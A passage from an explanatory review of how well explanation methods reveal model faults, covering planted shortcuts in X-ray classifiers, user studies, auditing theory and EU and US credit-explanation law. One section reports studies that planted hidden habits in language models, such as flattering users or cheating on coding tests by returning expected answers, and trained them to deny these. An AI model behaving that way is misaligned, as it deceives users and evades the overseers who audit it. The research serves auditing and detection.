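The second row is harder to interpret because Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut, even though three of the methods produced quite different maps for the faulty and normal models. Their conclusion is still reasonable in practice, since an engineer usually has no normal copy of the model for comparison, and on an X-ray without a tag, a map can at most highlight the empty area where the tag would have been.

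Attribution maps mostly failed to reveal blur, even when it was present. A map can show that the background matters, but not whether the model is responding to its sharpness or its content. The evidence on blur is less secure than the evidence on tags, because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

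### Concepts and training examples need the right question

Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV for the concept tests. A radiologist labelled the parts of the hand that doctors inspect to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and finger joints. The researchers added the shortcuts to this list of concepts and tested whether the scores differed between faulty and normal models. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, and it raised no false alarms about the normal models.

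When only the medical concepts were tested, the scores did not differ significantly between the models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an engineer who tested only wrists and finger joints would have had no reason to suspect a tag. An automatic discovery method that cuts images into segments and groups them into concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

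Influence rankings could reveal all three shortcuts, including the blur, if the test image contained the shortcut. The faulty model's top-ranked training images then included more images with the same shortcut. To find the tag this way, the engineer has to choose a test X-ray with a tag and notice that the top-ranked X-rays also have one. Sindlinger and colleagues also depended on their choice of query, using test sentences that relied on the pattern they had removed.

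A common check on influence rankings, which measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, made the faulty models look better. If every tagged training image shows a child before puberty, a ranking full of tagged images is also full of images from the matching class. The rankings came from simpler linear models trained to imitate the networks. Their outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the networks, so some errors may come from the imitation.

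### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

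| Model and group | Predictions only | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal model, warning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty model, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty model, warning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group conclusively rejected the faulty model, and only with a warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have raised doubts even without a warning, since the median fell from 4 for the normal model to 3 for the faulty one. The influence group's median was the same in every condition, so the training images didn't help participants tell the models apart.

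A median doesn't show how much people agreed. A median of 3 could mean that everyone was undecided, or that half the group wanted to deploy the model and half wanted to reject it. A low rating also doesn't prove that someone found the shortcut. The warned TCAV group rated the normal model lower too, so part of the effect may have been general suspicion. Of the 200 participants, 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so the study is weak evidence about specialists.

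An earlier study by the same group, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), shows that the type of fault also matters. The researchers trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, and attribution maps highlighted the background. But when the researchers trained a network on data with 10% of the labels flipped, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels (similarities of 0.73 to 0.99). Influence methods are better suited to this fault because they can rank the mislabelled examples.

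In that study, 54 people rated dog-breed models using attribution maps. They firmly rejected the models trained on wrong labels, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the model with the background shortcut. Most said the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

### What a counterfactual would show

The 2022 study did not test counterfactual explanations, but its spurious score suggests that one could reveal the shortcut. Suppose the faulty model classifies an untagged hand X-ray as "late puberty", and the engineer searches for the smallest change to the image that would change the prediction to "pre-puberty". Adding the tag would do this for more than 85% of such images. If the search returned that change, the engineer would see the added tag and could discover the shortcut without having suspected it.

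Whether the search finds the tag depends on how it measures distance. The X-rays had 299 × 299 pixels, or 89,401 in all. Suppose the tag changes 1,000 pixels by 0.8 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that changing every pixel by an invisible 0.01 also flips the decision. The straight-line distances are

tag: √(1,000 × 0.8²) ≈ 25.3

noise: √(89,401 × 0.01²) ≈ 3.0

The search would therefore return the noise, and the engineer would learn nothing about the tag. If the search instead minimised the number of changed pixels, it would favour the tag. Limiting the search to images from a generator that produces only realistic X-rays would also rule out the noise, but the search could find the tag only if the generator had learned to draw tags.

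The starting image and the target class matter too. A search for "early puberty" wouldn't add the tag, because the tag marks a different class. Erasing the tag from an X-ray of a child who hasn't reached puberty may not change the decision, because the bones are also evidence for that class.

*Attri-Net* (2024) comes close to this experiment. Its classifier learns what would have to change in an image to add or remove a disease, and bases its predictions on those changes. The developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. A summary image for "enlarged heart" clearly showed the text, and the most important 10% of its pixels covered 74.7% of the text. After the developers trained the model to ignore that area, the figure fell to 0.2%. The explanation is part of the model's design, so the result may not carry over to post hoc counterfactuals,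 and the developers already knew what they had planted.

Other researchers use counterfactual images to test whether a model relies on a shortcut, which measures reliance well but requires someone to suspect the shortcut first. The method in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) adds or removes the suspected feature and measures how much the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of disease to real chest X-rays, and its results suggest that models trained to detect several diseases may use shortcuts. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that such tests work even when the test data has the same bias as the training data, where ordinary accuracy scores can't reveal the shortcut.

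### Can people find biases with counterfactuals?

The best evidence on users comes from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in leg position, and made the animals' colour and block shape partly predictive of the class. They then asked people whether each of five attributes was relevant to a classifier. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw automatically discovered concepts, and a third saw only images sorted by the model's output.

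| Correct answers | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not significant among the 192 people whose answers counted. Counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias, but they also slightly changed the background, and 12 people took this as evidence that the background mattered. The concept group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The concepts highlighted regions of the image, and several attributes, such as colour and shape, occupied the same region.

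This result is compatible with TCAV's success with warned users. Sixt and colleagues showed people unnamed concepts that software had discovered, whereas TCAV scores a concept that someone has named. Participants also received a list of five attributes to judge, so even the counterfactual group didn't have to think of the bias themselves.

Explanations can also change people's confidence without helping them find a fault. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated 240 predictions on a five-point scale. Counterfactuals raised their confidence in correct positive predictions by 0.15 points more than attribution maps did. For false positives, the difference was 0.04 points and not significant. The study had no planted shortcut, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have noticed one.

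### Language models with planted rules and habits

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each input listed ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule depended on one to four of them. Some models also learned to state the true rule, some learned to state a false one, and some gave no reasons. A stronger language model then saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of an explanation method, and had to predict the other decisions.

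| Information about the ten decisions | Models trained to give no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Also relevance patching, a related attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

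Attribution helped by about 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no reliable benefit. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each method's scores separated the facts used in the rule from the others. Attribution scores separated them with an AUC above 0.79, while SAE scores were at chance, about 0.5. The SAE latents described the contents of the input, which the investigator could already read.

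These rules were unusually easy to find with attribution, because every possible cause was a labelled field in the input. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task. They trained each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator could chat with each model and then make ten guesses about its habit.

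Investigations using chat alone produced a correct guess 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another language model to write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 after the SAE showed latents related to AI governance, though two of the prompting tools reached 15 in 16.

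The investigator sometimes missed a habit despite seeing evidence of it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. People in the shortcut studies also saw relevant evidence but often couldn't work out what was wrong.

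These results depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found planted behaviours more easily when models had learned them from documents describing the behaviour rather than from example conversations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that more realistic training often made planted behaviours harder to detect with methods that use a model's internals. A method's success on a planted fault may therefore overstate how well it would find a natural one.

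### Searching without a suspect

Some newer methods look for shortcuts that nobody has named. One groups attribution maps from many images, so a cluster of maps highlighting the same corner might reveal a tag there. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this grouping worked poorly for complex features and when few images lacked the shortcut. In the same study, adding counterfactual images to the training data corrected faulty models most consistently, and it didn't need labels showing which images contained the shortcut.

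*DEXTER* (2025) generates images and text to describe the features a classifier uses. For one classifier's "dog sled" class, an existing dataset lists all five of the most active features as spurious. Its 100-person study compared how well different explanations matched the classifier's attention, but didn't test whether participants could find an unknown fault. Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence combines concept-based and influence explanations, but someone still has to choose the behaviour to trace.

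*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) gives a more complete example. Its method found that a classifier of chest X-ray reports associated the phrase "chest examination" with "no finding", meaning no disease. The researchers then added the phrase to every report. The classifier correctly identified 2.1% more of the healthy cases and 2.2% fewer of the diseased ones, which confirmed that the phrase affected the classifier's decisions.

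The search found the suspect phrase here, so nobody had to think of it in advance. But someone still had to recognise that the phrase gives no information about a patient's health. That was easy for "chest examination" and would be easy for a hospital tag. It would be harder for a feature such as the type of X-ray machine, if a hospital uses its portable machine mainly for patients too ill to move.

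## What an auditor can conclude from an explanation

In the planted-fault experiments, researchers could compare each explanation with a fault they had introduced themselves. An auditor has no known fault to compare an explanation with. The auditor usually has an explanation of one decision and wants to know how the model treats other people.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, judge an explanation by what it rules out. Many models could produce the same prediction for one applicant, and they may treat other applicants very differently. An explanation of that prediction is uninformative if it doesn't let an auditor rule out any of these ways of treating other applicants.

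### The definition

Let F be the set of models that the auditor considers possible, f the actual model, x₀ the applicant and E(f, x₀) the explanation. Two smaller sets matter:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

Now draw a random sample S of n other applicants, and write F|S for all the combinations of outputs that models in a set F could give them. The explanation is informative if

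Pr(F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S) > 0

There is some chance of drawing a group of applicants for whom the explanation rules out a combination of outputs that the prediction alone allowed.

Suppose an auditor knows that the bank's loan formula is linear and that the applicant with income 5 and savings 1 scores −1. Another applicant, with income 8 and savings 1, could still have any score. The gradient (0.5, 0.5) gives the auditor both weights, and the known score then fixes the constant at −4, so the second applicant must score 0.5. But if the auditor knows only that the formula has a gradient everywhere, and not that it is linear, the second applicant could have any score even with this explanation, because the gradient may change between the two applicants.

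The definition refers to a sample because almost every explanation rules out at least one model. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 6, and gives one output at each end point, or leaf. The output is constant within a leaf, so its gradient is 0 for nearly every applicant. Learning that the gradient is 0 rules out only the trees that split exactly at this applicant's values, so the auditor learns nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

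### Which explanations pass

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if income is below 6 and savings are below 2, the bank denies the loan". Its precision is the share of the people it covers who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
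|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP (marginal version) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | A tree of any depth |
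| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

The guarantee matters so much for counterfactuals because it covers a whole region of inputs. If income 6 and savings 2 is the nearest approved input by straight-line distance, then the bank denies everyone less than 1.41 from the original applicant, including someone with income 5.5 and savings 1.5. Without the guarantee, the auditor learns only that the bank approves people with income 6 and savings 2. Search programs for complex models rarely come with this guarantee, so the counterfactuals auditors receive nearly always establish the decision for only one input. A precision of exactly 1 is also hard to establish,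 since testing any number of people covered by a rule can't prove that it has no exceptions.

### Why SHAP leaves so much open

The proof for SHAP relies on the calculation using only limited information about the model. For the applicant with income 5 and savings 1, it uses the outputs for people with income 5 and any savings, the outputs for people with savings 1 and any income, and the average output over everyone. The model's output for someone with income 8 and savings 2 therefore affects the scores only through that overall average.

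Suppose a very deep tree imitates the loan formula and gives the second person a score of 1. A developer could add a tiny leaf around income 8 and savings 2 with a score of −1, then raise the output slightly somewhere else to restore the average. The bank would now deny the second person, but the first applicant's SHAP values would not change. The developer could do the same for any finite list of people, provided none of them has exactly the first applicant's income or savings. The theorem therefore assumes continuous features and doesn't cover a field such as the number of dependants, where many applicants have the same value.

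A known limit on a tree's depth makes the explanation informative because it also limits the number of leaves. A tree with maximum depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If the maximum depth is 3, the original applicant and seven others can use up all eight leaves, leaving no spare leaf for restoring the SHAP values.

SHAP fails even for models that add up a separate tree for each feature. In these models, each SHAP value is exactly that feature's contribution minus its average contribution. An auditor who sees the correct SHAP value for an income of 5 still can't infer the contribution of an income of 8, which could be almost anything if the income tree can have any depth.

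Günther and colleagues prove that the uninformative combinations in the table stay uninformative for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the proof requires rules that don't overlap. An auditor who collects a thousand SHAP explanations still can't rule out with certainty any way the model might treat the next thousand applicants. Günther and colleagues leave open what the auditor could conclude with high probability, which is usually what an auditor needs.

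### Real models are not arbitrary functions

One can object that no bank would add tiny leaves around particular people. These results, like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, describe a worst case that ordinary training may rarely produce.

However, training can produce something similar. Members of the same group trained a standard random forest, which averages many decision trees, on survey data from people in California to predict whether someone has a high income. In the example they plot, the counterfactual changed a person's prediction to "high income" by increasing their working hours, but a slightly larger increase changed it back to "low income". This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

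The objection is strongest when an engineer uses explanations to look for bugs, because the engineer can test each suspicion on the model. Günther and colleagues accept this use. The objection is weaker when an explanation is the only evidence someone has, as it often is for an applicant rejected by a bank. The applicant can't tell whether the bank's model is smooth or jagged, because the explanation looks the same in both cases.

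An auditor could ask the bank to document a limit on the model's complexity, but the limit has to be tight. Many credit models add up the outputs of 100 or more small trees. A sum of 100 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 300. The proof then guarantees that a SHAP explanation rules something out only for samples of about 2³⁰⁰ applicants, far more people than have ever lived. Passing the test is necessary but not enough to make an explanation useful.

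### Explanation cards

A more practical remedy is for providers to attach to each explanation a card listing the valid conclusions from it, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

A 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account is refused a loan. The bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had $14,000, so she plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year and save it for two years. Her plan assumes that the bank will still approve the loan when she is two years older and has a higher income, and that saving more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt. The counterfactual supports none of these assumptions, because it describes only one input, in which she has her current age and income and exactly $14,000.

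Their example of a card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutsche Mark (DM), the former currency. The applicant has no savings, and the advice is to open a savings account and put in 100 DM. The rest of the card covers four points:

- The advice holds as long as savings are above 100 DM and the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Saving more than 100 DM does no harm, since the range has no upper limit.
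- Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants could lead to another denial.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings receive the same decision and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is the most useful part, because someone who opened both accounts on the same day would have followed the original advice and might still be refused.

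Formally, a counterfactual x′ is stable if there are lower and upper limits, l and u, on each feature, with x′ strictly between them, such that the bank approves every input between l and u. For a decision tree, these are the limits of the leaf that contains x′. The provider finds the group of similar applicants by taking the part of the original applicant's leaf from which the same change leads into the leaf that contains x′.

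In the loan formula, the advice to raise savings to 3 isn't stable, because it puts the applicant exactly on the boundary, where any fall in income means denial. Advice to raise savings to 4 would be stable. The bank could then promise the applicant approval as long as income stays above 4.5 and savings above 3.5, because those two numbers add up to 8.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual is informative if it comes with either kind of region and uninformative otherwise. A promise that more savings will also work isn't enough by itself, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual in every other feature, and a random applicant almost never does.

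They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP with a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22, the card shows the SHAP values for age of similar patients. The provider also varies each patient's age, reruns the model and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as a band. If the band is narrow, the doctor can use the SHAP plot to judge how age affects the prediction for such patients. For one patient, the band was very wide. The SHAP values of similar patients rose with age, but this patient's predicted risk fell when the provider raised only their age. The band is the most reliable part of the card, and it doesn't depend on SHAP because it comes from running the model on edited inputs.

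Cards also have limits. The regions are easy to read off a single tree but harder to find for a forest or a neural network. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether cards prevent misreadings. A card describes the current model, so the bank would have to recompute it after retraining. It also covers only edits to the form, not their side effects in the applicant's life.

### What an outsider can check

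How much an auditor can verify depends on what the company provides.

| Explanation | What the company must provide | What the auditor can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Queries | The changed input gets the other decision | Whether a closer or more revealing change exists |
| SHAP | Queries and the baseline data | The scores, by recomputing them | How the model treats people unlike those tested |
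| Integrated gradients | Gradients and the baseline | The scores, by recomputing them | The same |
| Influence ranking | Weights, gradients and the training examples | Whether removing the flagged examples and retraining changes the behaviour | Whether the company handed over all the data |
| Concept test | Activations, gradients and the probe dataset | Whether other examples of the concept give the same result | Concepts that nobody tested |

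Counterfactuals are the easiest to check, since one query is enough. An auditor can also check an explanation card with queries alone, using the sampling test that Cheon and colleagues applied to recourse. If the model approves all 299 inputs drawn at random from the card's region of guaranteed approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model denies fewer than 1% of the inputs there. If the region has no upper limit, the auditor must choose a realistic range to sample from. With white-box access to a decision tree, the auditor could read the limits of the leaf and confirm that the guarantee holds for the whole region.

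Every check depends on the auditor testing the model that made the decisions. To verify this, the auditor can resubmit old applications and compare the results with the bank's records. A mismatch reveals a problem, but a perfect match doesn't prove that the tested model and the one the bank used agree on other applicants.

A provider can also make a model's explanations look harmless by shaping the model or choosing which explanations to present, so auditors should compute explanations themselves where they can. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) suggests that lenders publish their causal assumptions before using a model. Even an honest explanation is limited evidence of fairness, because post hoc methods can't certify that a model reaches its decisions fairly, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* concludes.

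Some regulators can demand more than query access. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's AI Office may order companies to give it access to their AI systems and to explain them. It may also appoint independent auditors. The provision doesn't specify whether access includes weights, activations or training data. It mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A bank that trains its own credit model would normally answer to national authorities instead.

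### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except systems for detecting fraud.

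As of December 2026, this right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, appears to be in force, but the rules it depends on, which classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk, are not. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the 2026 regulation didn't change it for Article 86. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that dates the regulation doesn't specifically address stay as they were. But the regulation postponed the classification rules to 2 December 2027. It is unclear what a court would do with a request made now. After December 2027, the Act will cover systems already on the market or in use only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

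Feature attribution seems to fit the "main elements" of a decision best, because it scores every input, while a counterfactual may mention only one. But the scores depend on a baseline that the applicant may never see. None of the four types of explanation covers the system's role in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the system, so the bank has to describe that itself.

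### Automated credit scoring under EU data protection law

An older duty already applies to fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The person has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

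That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, and the bank could follow it by telling the applicant that savings of $30,000 would have led to approval. But this explains little of the "procedure and principles", because it doesn't reveal the weight on income or the decisions for other combinations of inputs. An explanation card would explain more, because it describes a region of inputs and lists which other changes matter.

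The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. An official could therefore examine details of a model that the applicant never sees.

### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons. Reporting only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Feature attribution fits this duty best because the lender has to rank the factors that lowered the score.

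The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons for a denial. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. As with the loan formula, changing the baseline from one average to the other can change which feature counts most against the applicant, so a lender can lawfully give different main reasons for the same denial depending on the method it uses.

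Lenders may also use other methods if the results are substantially similar. Similarity is hard to check for a complex model because it doesn't assign separate points to each factor. SHAP values can stand in for those points, but when inputs are correlated, the top reason can change each time the lender retrains the model. A lender can also give "length of employment" as a principal reason without explaining how much longer the applicant would need to work, or whether that would be enough.

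Influence rankings and concept tests suit none of these duties well. An influence ranking would point the applicant to other borrowers' records, which the bank usually can't disclose. A concept such as "unstable job" may be easy to understand, but the commentary requires a lender's reasons to be factors that its system actually scored. A concept bottleneck model does score its concepts, so a lender that used one could give them as reasons. But if information about the applicant's district had leaked into the "stable job" score, the stated reason would be incomplete.
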